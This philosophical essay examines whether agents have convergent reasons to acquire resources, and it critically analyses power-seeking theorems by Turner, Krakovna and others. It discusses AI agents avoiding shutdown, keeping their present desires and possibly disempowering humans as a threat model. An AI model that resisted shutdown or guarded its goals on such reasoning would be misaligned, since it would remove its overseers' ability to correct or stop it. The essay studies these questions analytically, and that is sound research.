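
If wanting something is enough to give an agent reasons, the quickest way to get more reasons is to want more things. An agent could adopt the end of touching every lamp post in town, or of avoiding every one, and either end would give it as many reasons as there are lamp posts. Premise 3 supports both equally, and it gives no basis for choosing between any two ends that generate the same number of reasons.

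Philosophers call the underlying difficulty *bootstrapping*. An end can't justify itself, so it seems an agent shouldn't be able to create a reason for a means simply by adopting an end that the means would serve. The accumulation argument makes this worse, because it would let an agent justify adopting an end by citing the reasons that adopting it would create.

Rippon explains why the problem is hard to avoid. If people have reason to take the means to any end they have, they can bootstrap new reasons by adopting new ends. If they have reason to take the means only to ends they should have, it is hard to explain what is rational about a clever criminal's planning. Rippon answers with a wide-scope principle, which an agent can satisfy by taking the means or by dropping the end, much as Ana can comply by keeping her promises or by making none. On this principle, an agent that adopted a thousand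 new ends would gain nothing by doing so and would have a thousand new ways to be inconsistent.

Still, people sometimes seem to have too few reasons. Someone who has just retired, with nothing to do and nobody depending on them, might sensibly look for a new purpose. This is perhaps the best example in favour of premise 3. But learning to play the cello might help them in a way that a thousand trivial ends would not. They want an absorbing activity or the company of other people, and either would explain why they should take something up. So an agent can have reason to acquire *some* ends if it wants the kind of life that having ends makes possible, but a machine that wants only to count sand does not want that kind of life.

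Persson's paper suggests a further limit. In its example, a demon threatens someone with severe pain unless they desire a saucer of mud. The threat gives them a reason to want to have this desire, and perhaps to try to acquire it, but it doesn't show that the mud is good in any way. Similarly, a reason to acquire a new end would not show that what the end aims at is worth having.

### Holding means for unknown ends

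The accumulation argument can be repaired by dropping the idea that it is good to have more reasons. An agent that does not know what its ends will be next year still has reason to hold means that would serve many of the ends it might have.

Suppose an agent expects to have one of three ends, each equally likely, and can prepare today by getting one tool. A specialised tool would be worth 10 for one end and nothing for the other two, so its expected value is about 3.3. A general tool would be worth 6 for any of the three, so the agent should get that one. If the agent became more than 60 per cent confident of having a particular end, it should get the specialised tool for that end instead.

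Now suppose there are ten equally likely ends. The expected worth of a specialised tool falls to 1, but the general tool is still worth 6. The general tool now serves more of the agent's possible ends, but its value has risen only relative to the alternatives. If getting the tool meant giving up more than 6, the agent should not get it, however many ends it could serve.

John Rawls's theory of *primary goods* is the classic example of this kind of reasoning. Sharadin explains these as goods that a rational and reasonable person would want no matter what their conception of the good is, because such a person can form, revise and pursue goals. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing who they would be or what they would value. Even without knowing their own plans, they could ask for liberties, opportunities and income. Rawls thought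 they would choose principles that guaranteed basic rights and made the worst-off position as good as possible.

This argument supports having enough much better than it supports having ever more. Sharadin describes the conclusion as an instrumental reason to secure a "minimally acceptable" distribution. People behind the veil are choosing how to share things with others, and they have no special reason to want whoever turns out to be richest to be richer still.

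Having more resources also doesn't help with some conceptions of the good. A monk who has taken a vow of poverty has no use for a larger income. Someone who wants to farm in a close village where nobody is much richer than anyone else may find that wealth makes that life impossible, even if all the wealth goes to their neighbours. Rawls responded that nobody has to accept a larger share than they want. This answers the monk's case, since he can give the money away, but the villager can't restore the village by refusing their own share. So primary goods are useful for many ways of life but not equally useful for all, and an agent that already knows which way of life it wants should decide what to acquire on that basis.

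The people behind the veil have ends but don't know what they are. An agent preparing for next year, however, may be preparing for ends it doesn't currently have, and it isn't obvious that those ends give it reasons now.

*Subjectivists* hold that an agent's reasons depend on its desires. Lin (2017), in *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons*, calls the view that present reasons depend on present desires "presentist". Parfit's Agony Argument threatens this view. Presentism seems to imply that someone who could easily avoid agony next week has no reason to do so if avoiding it would serve none of their present desires, which is very hard to believe. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit is partly right, because future reasons sometimes have authority in present deliberation. Subjectivists disagree about whether to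 accommodate this by counting only current desires as fundamental or by counting future ones too.

If the paperclip agent foresees that it will want cakes, and its future desires count as well as its present ones, it has a reason to keep the oven after all, though its desire for paperclips might outweigh that reason.

However, an agent can't give weight to every desire it might come to have. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, discusses how people infer "I should do it" from "I'll be glad I did it". In one example, she was deciding whether to go to a film or work on her paper, and realised that if she worked on the paper she would be glad the next day. The inference seems excellent in that case, but it fails in others. If a pill would make someone love counting blades of grass, they would be glad they had taken it, but that is no reason to take it. An agent has more reason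 to consider a desire that will arise whatever it does than one that would exist only because of the choice it is supposed to justify. So the prospect of future ends might give an agent reason to prepare for them, but not to create more of them.

### Becoming better at responding to reasons

What remains of the accumulation argument is mostly option value, which depends on the agent learning something before it chooses. But an agent that knows exactly how it will use an ability can also have reason to gain it. Someone who has promised to translate a Polish letter next month, and doesn't know Polish, has a reason to study. This reason can be very strong, but no stronger than the reasons for translating the letter. Once the person can read Polish well enough, the promise gives them no reason to learn Czech.

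The ability to reason well helps an agent act on whatever reasons it has, including ones it hasn't yet recognised. If agents had no reason to get better at recognising and acting on reasons in general, it would be difficult to explain why a muddled person should try to think more clearly.

The simplest explanation is that clearer thinking serves the person's ends. Suppose they will face a hundred choices, get one in ten wrong, and lose 10 from each mistake. They can expect to lose 100 in total, so a course that halves their errors is worth 50. This explanation works well for someone with sensible ends, but some people need to become more rational about the ends themselves. Parfit describes a man who doesn't mind pain if it will come on a future Tuesday. He has reason to lose this indifference, but his present ends may not give him that reason, since he is doing fine by his own standards.

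Some theories make this especially puzzling. Suppose a person has reason to do only what they would want to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has no need to become more rational and so presumably wouldn't want to. The theory then implies that nobody has reason to become more rational, which is absurd.

One could instead ask what a fully rational version of the person would want them to do *in their actual condition*. The rational version would presumably recommend the course. But a wish that only the rational version has may be unable to explain anything the actual person does, and many philosophers think that a reason must be something a person could act on. Another solution is to describe the act differently. Enrolling on the course is a way of becoming more rational, but also of losing less money on bets. Even a fully rational person could want to lose less money,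 so the theory is compatible with there being a reason to enrol, as long as enrolling can be described in the second way.

If reasons don't depend on desires, the pain that the man will feel on Tuesday already gives him a reason to avoid it, though he fails to respond to that reason. He has a reason to become more rational because he could then act on this reason and others that he now neglects. He would have this reason to become more rational even if doing so left him with fewer reasons in total.

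So the hardest case for anyone who denies that there are general reasons about reasons doesn't support premise 3 or especially favour acquiring resources. An agent that responds better to reasons will also respond better to the reasons against acquiring resources, and may stop hoarding them. More rationality also isn't always better. Parfit imagined a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational so that a robber's threats no longer work on him.

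### Excluding a reason

Raz's second-order reasons can work against accumulation. He calls a reason not to act for certain other reasons an *exclusionary reason*. *The point of exclusionary reasons* (Heuer, 2023) quotes his claim that these are "crucial to our understanding" of promises, orders and authority, among other things. *In Defence of Second-Order Reasons* (Sekine, 2026) explains that Raz wanted to account for how a rule or an obligation can mean that a decision is no longer ours to make, even when the reasons for disobeying are weightier.

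Suppose Mira and her business partner own a workshop full of unused machines. She promises him not to buy any more on the chance that they will be useful one day. A lathe then comes up for sale. It might well be useful one day, which is a reason to buy it, but she has promised not to act on that reason. If a customer placed an order that required a lathe, she could still buy it to fill the order.

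This differs from a promise not to buy a lathe at all, which would be a first-order reason against buying one. Whiting notes that the same consideration can be both a first-order and a second-order reason, with a different weight in each role. A command not to acquire something is often both.

A first-order reason can defeat another only by *outweighing* it, so a plain promise not to buy the lathe, like a scruple of fixed weight against stealing, would give way to a large enough benefit. An exclusionary reason isn't weighed against the benefit. Because Mira has one, she shouldn't buy the lathe for its possible usefulness, however useful it might turn out to be.

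Exclusion also differs from *undercutting*, in which something weakens or removes a reason. If Kelly has promised to meet Dave at the pub and he releases her, the promise no longer gives her any reason to go. Mira's promise, however, doesn't make the lathe less useful. Whiting uses regret to show the difference. If Kelly goes to the cinema after Dave has released her, she has no broken promise to regret. But if Mira leaves the lathe, she can reasonably be sorry to miss it, just as she could if stronger reasons had outweighed her reason to buy it.

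Exclusionary reasons have limits too. Owens, in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, says that someone who has promised to go on holiday should still take into account a moderately serious injury suffered just before leaving. Which considerations an exclusionary reason rules out depends on what the promise or order was meant to exclude, and people may disagree about that.

Exclusion is hard to reconcile with the usual account, on which an agent ought to do whatever it has most reason to do. Suppose Mira's reasons to buy the lathe outweigh her reasons against, but her promise excludes most of the reasons to buy it. If she ought not to buy it, she ought to act against the balance of reasons. Raz regards this as an advantage of his view, according to *Weighing Reasons*, but several other philosophers regard it as a defect.

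Whiting shows why Raz's defenders can't simply keep the usual account. Suppose Kelly has promised to choose a school on educational grounds. School A is educationally better, but her career gives her weightier reasons to choose school B. On the usual account, she should choose B, and she should also keep her promise. She would then have to choose B on educational grounds, which makes no sense because those grounds count against B.

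According to Sekine, Raz argues that exclusionary reasons prevail because they often leave room for *conforming* with both the exclusionary reason and the reason it excludes. To conform with a reason is to do what it favours, whether or not one does it for that reason. Mira can keep her promise and still get the lathe if a customer's order gives her another reason to buy it, but she breaks the promise if she buys it because it might be useful. Raz thinks that in at least some conflicts like this, one should do whatever allows the most conformity overall. This explanation is less convincing when no customer places an order, because Mira then has to go without the lathe to keep her promise.

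### Acting for a reason for a reason

Whiting argues that there are no second-order reasons. On his view, reasons must be able to guide us, so if something is a reason for a person to act, it must be possible for the person to act for that reason. Kelly's promise is supposedly a reason to choose a school for educational reasons. To be guided by it, she would have to choose the school because it is educationally better, and her promise would have to be her reason for choosing on that basis. Whiting denies that anyone can be guided in this way by a reason to act for a reason.

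He supports this with an argument about credit. Suppose Kelly goes to the pub because she promised to meet Dave, and she acts on the promise because she will be rewarded for behaving creditably. Whiting thinks that anyone who acts for a good, undefeated reason deserves credit, but Kelly apparently doesn't deserve any. So she can't really have been acting on her promise, even though we supposed she was.

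Whiting says that if Kelly tells a friend she chose on educational grounds because she promised to, the promise may only explain why those grounds moved her. It might have led her to turn her attention to them and away from her career, which would make it an ordinary reason for a mental act.

Sekine replies that Whiting's argument relies on a badly chosen example. Suppose Kelly goes to the pub because she promised to, and does so out of respect for the practice of promising. She has a further reason for acting on her promise, but she still seems to deserve credit. If so, the reward is what spoils her action in the original example. Sekine also denies that acting for an undefeated reason is always creditable. Someone who chooses a normal glass of apple juice over a tiny one acts for an undefeated reason but deserves no credit.

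The juice example seems decisive against Whiting's principle about credit as he states it. The respect example is less clear, because respecting the practice of promising may just be acting on a promise in the right spirit, not a further reason for doing so. But even if so, Whiting needs to show that acting for a reason for a reason is always impossible, and a lack of credit in cases involving rewards is weak evidence for that.

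Whiting also argues that second-order reasons are reasons of the wrong kind. If a billionaire offers someone a reward for *intending* to drink a toxin, the offer makes the intention useful but gives them no reason to drink the toxin. Whiting thinks a promise to decide on certain grounds is similar. Sekine replies that the distinction between right and wrong kinds of reasons applies to attitudes such as intentions but doesn't obviously apply to actions.

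Whether people can keep a reason from influencing them is partly an empirical question. Sekine discusses a study in which judges considered a sexual assault case. Some also received evidence about the alleged victim's sexual history and had to decide whether a statute allowed them to use it. Of the judges who never received the evidence, 49.1 per cent would have convicted, compared with 7.7 per cent of those who received it and ruled it admissible and 20 per cent of those who received it and ruled it inadmissible. If the judges who ruled it inadmissible had ignored it completely, one would expect about 49 per cent of them to convict.

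Sekine concludes that excluding a reason is hard, but that some judges managed it. The figures don't quite establish that any did, because the judges decided for themselves whether the evidence was admissible, and those who ruled it out may already have been more inclined to convict. The study does suggest that an instruction not to be influenced by something is often ineffective, even with trained people who accept it.

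Sekine's examples mostly concern reasons *to* act for certain reasons, and he leaves open how well his account handles exclusionary ones. It is easy to imagine Mira obeying as long as nobody orders anything that needs a lathe, since she just doesn't buy one. The difficulty comes when a customer places a small order that hardly justifies the expense. She may tell herself that she is buying the lathe for the customer when she is really moved by its possible usefulness, and her partner would find it hard to tell. He would have done better to ask her not to buy any machine that costs more than the order would bring in. That promise would be a first-order reason, and he could check whether she had kept it.

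But a large enough benefit can outweigh an ordinary first-order reason. If exclusionary reasons exist, a reason to acquire might not be decisive however strong it became. For acquisition, this is the main issue at stake in the dispute.

An agent's own ends may even give it an exclusionary reason. Whiting notes that, for Raz, many second-order reasons are valid because following them helps people do what their first-order reasons favour. Suppose Mira wants only to make money, and has bought ten machines for 5 each because each looked likely to be useful. One earned 20 and the others earned nothing, so she lost 30. She would have done better with a rule against buying machines for their possible usefulness, although the rule would have prevented the one good purchase. If she later learned to recognise the good machine in advance, she could buy it alone and make 15, and she would no longer have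 this reason to follow the rule.

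## What the power-seeking theorems count

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to outcome *a*, or stay on, which lets it choose between outcomes *b* and *c*. Leaving out ties, there are six ways to rank the three outcomes. Two put *a* first, and four put *b* or *c* first. So an observer who thinks all six rankings are equally likely should expect the agent to stay on with probability two-thirds.

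But an agent that ranks *a* first has decisive reason to shut down. It has no reason to stay on just because it could have had one of the four rankings that favour staying on.

Several theorems about power-seeking are more elaborate counts of this kind. The best-known come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). They concern agents that do as well as possible by their own standards, and compare what would be best across many different standards.

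### A formula for power

In the model, an agent is always in one of a finite number of *states*. It chooses an *action*, which determines its next state, perhaps with some randomness. A *reward function* R gives each state a number, which is the reward the agent collects whenever it is in that state. A reward t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its full value, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an *optimal* policy collects the largest discounted total.

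Turner and colleagues think of power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by asking how well an agent in state s could do on average, over a range of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an agent starting in s collects by following an optimal policy for R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution. The remaining rewards start one step later, so dividing by γ removes that first step of discounting. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into an average reward per step. Without this, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

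For example, suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards. If it can choose among three such states, its POWER is 3/4.

POWER is an average of maxima, like the value that Kreps's diner places on a menu. But the diner doesn't know what they will want, while an agent in this model knows its own reward function and only the observer is uncertain about it. So a state can have high POWER and still be bad for a particular agent.

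POWER also depends on which reward functions go into the average. If they all reward shutdown and nothing else, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore don't rely on any one distribution of reward functions.

### What "most" means

Instead, they take a reward function, or a distribution over reward functions, and consider every way of shuffling which states get which rewards. They compare this to a vote. The statement

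POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ)

means that, whatever distribution one starts with, at least as many of its shuffled versions give s strictly more POWER than s′ as give it strictly less.

In the theorems' main example, an agent irreversibly chooses to shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Each room has two places, and the agent can move between them. In the right-hand room it can settle in either place. In the left-hand room it can settle in only one, because it has to leave the other as soon as it arrives. If the left-hand places are relabeled as right-hand places, every option on the left matches one on the right. The right-hand options therefore contain a *copy* of the left-hand options, plus the option of settling in the second place.

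To make this exact, Turner and colleagues record how much discounted time each policy would have the agent spend in each state. Let F(s) be the set of these records for an agent starting in s. Their two main theorems are then roughly as follows:

- *States with more options tend to have more power.* If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ.
- *Keeping options open tends to be optimal.* Suppose that the agent in s can take action a or action a′, and that the records for policies that take a contain a copy of those for policies that take a′. Suppose also that from s it can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of these actions, or an equivalent one. Then P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ) for every γ, where P is the probability that an action is optimal.

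The relabelling has to swap states in pairs and leave the others unchanged. If the larger set contains a further option that is uniquely best under some reward function, the comparison doesn't hold in reverse.

The proofs use the same idea as the count of six rankings. Whenever a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching places produces one that makes going right strictly better. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so those that favor going left can never outnumber those that favor going right.

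Turner and colleagues show that seeking power is not optimal by definition. They describe an environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Similarly, if a long road leads to three towns and a short road leads to two of them, the long road offers more choice, but only people who like the third town best should take it.

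The second theorem requires a lot of symmetry in the environment, which Turner and colleagues admit is hard to satisfy. They also prove a result for agents that care only about their long-run average reward (γ = 1). If such an agent could stay forever in any of at least three states, then for most reward functions it won't end up in any given one of them. Shutdown is one such state, and an agent that enters it can't leave, so most reward functions make it best not to enter. In Pac-Man, for instance, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, whereas surviving leaves thousands of possibilities open.

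The same result implies that, for most reward functions, a robot shouldn't settle in the exact centre of a room either. The difference is that it can pass through the centre and move on.

### Votes without weights

The theorems count each shuffled reward function once, however much is at stake for the agent. An agent that values *a* at 9.9 and *b* at 10 adds as much to the count for staying on as one that values them at 0 and 10. So the theorems concern how many possible agents have a decisive reason to keep their options open, assuming they care only about reward, but don't measure how strong that reason is.

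A penalty for keeping options open can change which choice most agents prefer. In the case with three outcomes, suppose each outcome's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Staying on is then better for two-thirds of agents. If staying on also reduced the value each agent got by 0.2, it would be better for only about 47 per cent of them. Turner and colleagues' method can represent few penalties that all agents share, because it treats a penalty as a low reward, and shuffling rewards among states moves low rewards elsewhere. Discounting is an exception, since it makes delay worse for any agent with good outcomes to wait for.

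### From shutdown to resources

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that capable agents will acquire resources, though people often cite their theorems as proof of it. They extrapolate from their results to agents with γ close to 1 and suggest that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents. They say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI systems will seek power and don't yet understand when seeking POWER would disempower others.

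There is a gap between the theorems and the conjecture because acquiring resources takes time. After spending fifty minutes earning money, the milk agent can do everything it could do before and more, but fifty minutes later. If it discounts future reward, those later options aren't a copy of the ones it has now, so they don't meet the condition of the second theorem. The delay matters little to an agent with γ close to 1, and it was also unimportant in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, but it does matter to many agents with a task to finish.

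Thorstad also objects that the theorems mainly concern avoiding shutdown, which he thinks belongs at a later stage of the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop a system that was already trying to take control, but not why it was trying to in the first place. Pointing out that agents seek POWER doesn't help, since that only means getting into a better position to achieve their goals, which could be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

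Defenders of the conjecture could reply that the two stages aren't so separate. If people can shut an agent down and it has reason to stop them, it may also have reason to take away their ability to do it. Thorstad accepts that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary for avoiding shutdown. But an agent might have much easier ways to avoid shutdown, such as doing its job well enough that nobody wants to shut it down, and resisting people might make shutdown more likely. So avoiding shutdown can give an agent some reason to gain control over people, but whether that reason is decisive depends on the agent's alternatives, which the theorems leave open.

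### Agents that don't optimise

Few real agents follow optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument doesn't depend on optimality. The paper considers any decision-making procedure with adjustable settings, such as a utility function or the rewards used to train a system.

Suppose the procedure can lead to an outcome in a small set A or a larger set B. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if every setting that leads to A can be shuffled into one that leads to B. If there are n ways to do this for each setting that leads to A, and the resulting settings are all different, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

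In a version of Pac-Man with three outcomes, set A contains death and set B contains eating a cherry and eating an apple. A utility maximiser is retargetable from A to B because you can swap the value it assigns to death with the value it assigns to either fruit. Turner and Tadepalli also describe an agent whose only setting is a number from 1 to 6, and which runs into the ghost only if the number is 1. It survives with five of the six numbers, although it has no preferences. An agent that always runs into the ghost isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

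Turner and Tadepalli then discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player collects treasure from a series of rooms. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no change in the rewards for treasure can make it leave. A better algorithm might learn to stay in the first room for a key. If we then swap the rewards for the key and a sword in another room, the algorithm will learn to leave and get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable and therefore train agents that seek power under most settings.

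The better algorithm can produce agents that leave the room, but whether it does depends on the rewards its designers choose. If designers can easily direct a method towards power, they can also direct it away from power. The behavior that most possible settings produce matters only if designers choose settings more or less blindly, or if training doesn't have the effects they expect.

### Goals that fit the training

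In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to include the effects of training. They define an agent's *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which its behaviour during training was optimal. During training in the game CoinRun, for example, an agent learns to reach a coin that is always at the end of the level. Its behaviour fits both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When other researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

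Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent a goal at random from this set. The agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down and can't reach any state it visited in training. Because it never visited the states it can now reach, shuffling their rewards doesn't affect how well its behaviour fitted the training.

If a goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent could keep returning to creates a new goal. An agent with this new goal will avoid shutdown if it is patient enough. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead a patient enough agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90 per cent when n is nine.

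This result arises partly because the agent in the model collects the reward for shutting down only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. Suppose γ is 0.95, shutting down is worth 10, and the agent can instead move to a state worth 1 per step and stay there. Staying there forever is worth 20, so the agent avoids shutdown even though shutting down is worth ten times as much as a single step in that state. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative. If every step before shutdown had a negative reward, an agent might prefer to shut down.

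They acknowledge these assumptions and hope future work will relax them. As Tarsney remarks, results that depend on substantial assumptions about goals or the environment give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals and environments.

### Dreamland

If agents avoid shutdown because it offers only one state, perhaps designers could make it offer more. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of what the agent could do in either room. By the second theorem, entering Dreamland is then at least as good as entering a room under most reward functions.

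The same thing happens in the case with three outcomes. Suppose shutting down lets the agent choose among ten harmless outcomes instead of leading only to *a*, while staying on still leads to *b* or *c*. If each of the twelve outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the probability that it should stay on falls from two-thirds to one-sixth.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then there is an easy way to make agents safe. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same and so value them similarly. Thorstad finds this more plausible, but he thinks it undermines the original argument, because one can't then infer much about an agent's behaviour from the number of states each action leads to.

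I think the reply needs to be more specific about what the agent values.

An agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* might care only about the items it is carrying, so a thousand rooms without treasure would be worth no more to it than one. Turner and Tadepalli analyse rewards of this kind, where the value of an outcome depends on a few of its features. Shuffling these rewards moves value between features, such as keys and swords, rather than between individual states. If all of Dreamland's states have the same relevant features, they count as a single outcome and Dreamland doesn't change the result. The world outside could still contain more distinct outcomes, because it has many different kinds of thing in it.

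This answers the dilemma, but only with an assumption about which differences the agent cares about. Turner and Tadepalli give an example of how much depends on such assumptions. Suppose a player has five possible moves, and every move except climbing down a ladder is fatal. Most ways of shuffling values among the five moves lead the player to its death, while most ways of shuffling values among the outcomes it could go on to reach keep it alive.

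### Values an agent could have had

Thorstad's most general objection is that an agent acts on its own values, so what it would do if they were shuffled doesn't tell us what it will do. In the example with two rooms, suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, each of the two places on the left at 2, each of the two on the right at 1, and everything else at 0. It will shut down, even though it would go right if the 3 were swapped with one of the 1s, and left if the 3 were swapped with one of the 2s.

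Shuffled values would be relevant if the agent could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad doubts this and uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Different parents and a different upbringing might have changed him, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had these two values the other way round. If he could also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500), 18 of the 24 ways of assigning the four values would make some crime the best option, but that doesn't mean he had a 75 per cent chance of being a criminal.

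Thorstad objected in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that some shuffled reward functions may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones, but they think it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

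Krakovna and Kramar's result provides a better answer because they shuffle only the rewards of states that the agent never visited in training, so we can't tell from its behaviour in training which of the shuffled versions it has learned. If training leaves those values to chance, the agent would be willing to shut down in a new situation only by luck.

However, Thorstad's values aren't random on streets his upbringing didn't cover, because he learned something general about how to treat people. The CoinRun agent also seems to have learned something general, which was to run to the end of the level. That was the wrong lesson, but the agent's behaviour in new levels was still closely related to what it had done before. So training can leave an agent with a bad goal even when the goals compatible with that training aren't all equally likely. Finding out how often trained agents resist shutdown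 requires studying how they generalise, and counting the goals that fit their training is no substitute.

### Turner's later view

Turner has since argued that claims about convergence always depend on assumptions about an AI's "psychology", meaning anything that affects how it decides what to do, including its goals, its habits and its way of searching for plans. Turner was responding to the argument that the danger lies in the space of possible plans itself, because most plans for achieving something very ambitious would be disastrous if anyone carried them out.

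In Turner's view, this conflates two claims. Instrumental convergence is about what most *goals* would lead an AI to do, while the other claim is about what most *successful plans* for a single goal would involve. The world determines which plans would succeed and how much an AI would reduce its chances by choosing a safe one, but not which plan the AI will choose. Given the same task, one AI might choose the plan most likely to succeed, while another might reject dangerous plans and keep looking for a safer one.

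Turner still thinks that AI systems might tend to choose dangerous plans, and that training them hard for success could be one cause. But this is a further claim about the systems, and it needs its own evidence. The need for separate evidence also fits the earlier theorems, since Turner and Tadepalli's stubborn agent has the same options as the others and still runs into the ghost.

One critic replied that a count can explain a great deal even when exceptions are possible in principle. Someone who closes a door between two connected containers of gas will almost never trap more than 55 per cent of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. A very fast and precise door could trap more, but ordinary doors don't. The comparison holds if AI systems choose among successful plans about as blindly as an ordinary door sorts particles. Designers who train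 a system to avoid certain plans are trying to make it more like the precise door, and one can find out how well they have succeeded only by examining the system.

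## What agents with randomly chosen ends would choose

The convergence thesis is supposed to help an observer who knows almost nothing about an agent's ends. Gallow and Tarsney use the same method to ask how much such an observer could predict. A *utility function* gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. An observer who doesn't know an agent's utility function can represent this ignorance as a probability distribution over all the functions the agent might have. If the agent always maximises expected utility, the observer can then work out which choices are more likely.

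### Two descriptions of ignorance

Gallow considers *worlds*, meaning complete ways that things could turn out. He calls an agent's desires "sampled randomly" if the observer's probabilities meet three conditions:

- The average value that the observer expects the agent to give a world is the same for every world. Call it μ.
- The agent is as likely to value a world at a given amount above μ as at the same amount below it.
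- Learning how much the agent values some worlds gives the observer no information about how much it values others.

For some results he also assumes that the values all follow the same normal distribution, or bell curve.

Tarsney uses a different set of three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must leave the probability unchanged, as in Turner and colleagues' shuffling. The observer must not rule out any range of utility functions in advance. There must also be no chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, since such an agent would in effect have no ends.

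Tarsney's conditions let an observer expect a hard-to-please agent, one that finds most outcomes nearly worthless and a few wonderful. Gallow's conditions rule out that expectation because they make a hard-to-please agent exactly as likely as an equally easy-to-please one.

### Some desires favour every act

Suppose buying a ticket gives an agent a 1 per cent chance of becoming rich, and not buying one gives it no chance. An agent that values being rich at 1 and everything else at 0 ought to buy the ticket, and an agent with those values swapped ought not to. Any larger and smaller number could replace the 1 and 0, so infinitely many desires favour each choice.

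Gallow proves that for any two acts, A and B, whose expected consequences differ, some possible desires favour A and others favour B. Some set of worlds must be more likely if the agent does A than if it does B. An agent that gives all of those worlds one value and all other worlds a lower value will prefer A, and an agent with the two values swapped will prefer B. So however useful a resource is, some possible agents have decisive reason to leave it alone.

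This doesn't yet count against the convergence thesis, which is about what is likely. Even numbers and multiples of a thousand are both infinitely many, but a whole number picked at random between one and a million is far more likely to be even. To say which desires are more common, one needs a probability distribution over desires.

Gallow proves that an agent with randomly sampled desires is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as to prefer B to A. Roughly, this is because every set of desires that favours A has an equally likely mirror image that favours B, in which each value is the same distance from μ but on the opposite side. So if the agent has only two possible acts, the observer can predict its choice no better than chance, even if one of the acts is seizing a power station.

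Gallow usually assumes that a world includes the act that led to it, so no world could result from two different acts. He calls decisions with such worlds *grand world* decisions. In these decisions, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi can also prefer not to take a break from calculating to collect atoms. If worlds left out what the agent did, its preferences between worlds couldn't include this one.

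### Leaving less to chance

With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best, even when either act in any pair is equally likely to be the better one. Suppose acts A and B each lead to one world for certain, while C is a coin toss between two other worlds. If the agent's values for the four worlds are drawn from the same normal distribution, A and B each have about a 35 per cent chance of being the act the agent should choose, and C has about a 30 per cent chance.

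C's expected utility is the average of two values, and an average is less likely to be extreme than a single value. C is therefore seldom the best or the worst act. Since an agent chooses only the best act, it seldom chooses C.

Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by the formula

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²),

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the agent does A. The measure is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a coin toss, and lower still for an act that might lead to many worlds. He proves that if an agent's values follow the same normal distribution, raising an act's score makes the agent more likely to choose it. But he also proves that an agent with n possible acts will choose any given one with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three acts, that is 25 per cent, however much an act leaves to chance.

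This bias doesn't clearly favour any of the means on Bostrom's list. An agent that makes itself more intelligent can't easily foresee what it will choose afterwards, so enhancing its cognition seems to leave more to chance. Keeping a highly disruptive agent running may also leave more to chance. Gallow argues that a plan to get rid of people could be very unpredictable because it would depend on how they responded, even if history would be more predictable without them.

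### Keeping present desires

Suppose an agent will later choose between *a* and *b*, and can first change its desires so that it will certainly pick *a*. If it cares only about which of the two it gets, it never has reason to make the change. An agent that now prefers *a* will get *a* anyway, and one that now prefers *b* would miss out on *b* by changing.

An agent might also care whether its desires change. It then has to compare three worlds: one where it changes its desires and gets *a*, one where it keeps them and gets *a*, and one where it keeps them and gets *b*. Changing is best only if it values the first world most. If the values of all three come from the same distribution, the chance of that is one in three, so the agent keeps its desires with probability two-thirds.

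Gallow expects something similar in many other decisions, and considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But there are exceptions, such as an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing either button makes it want only to press the other, so it can't do what it wants without changing what it wants.

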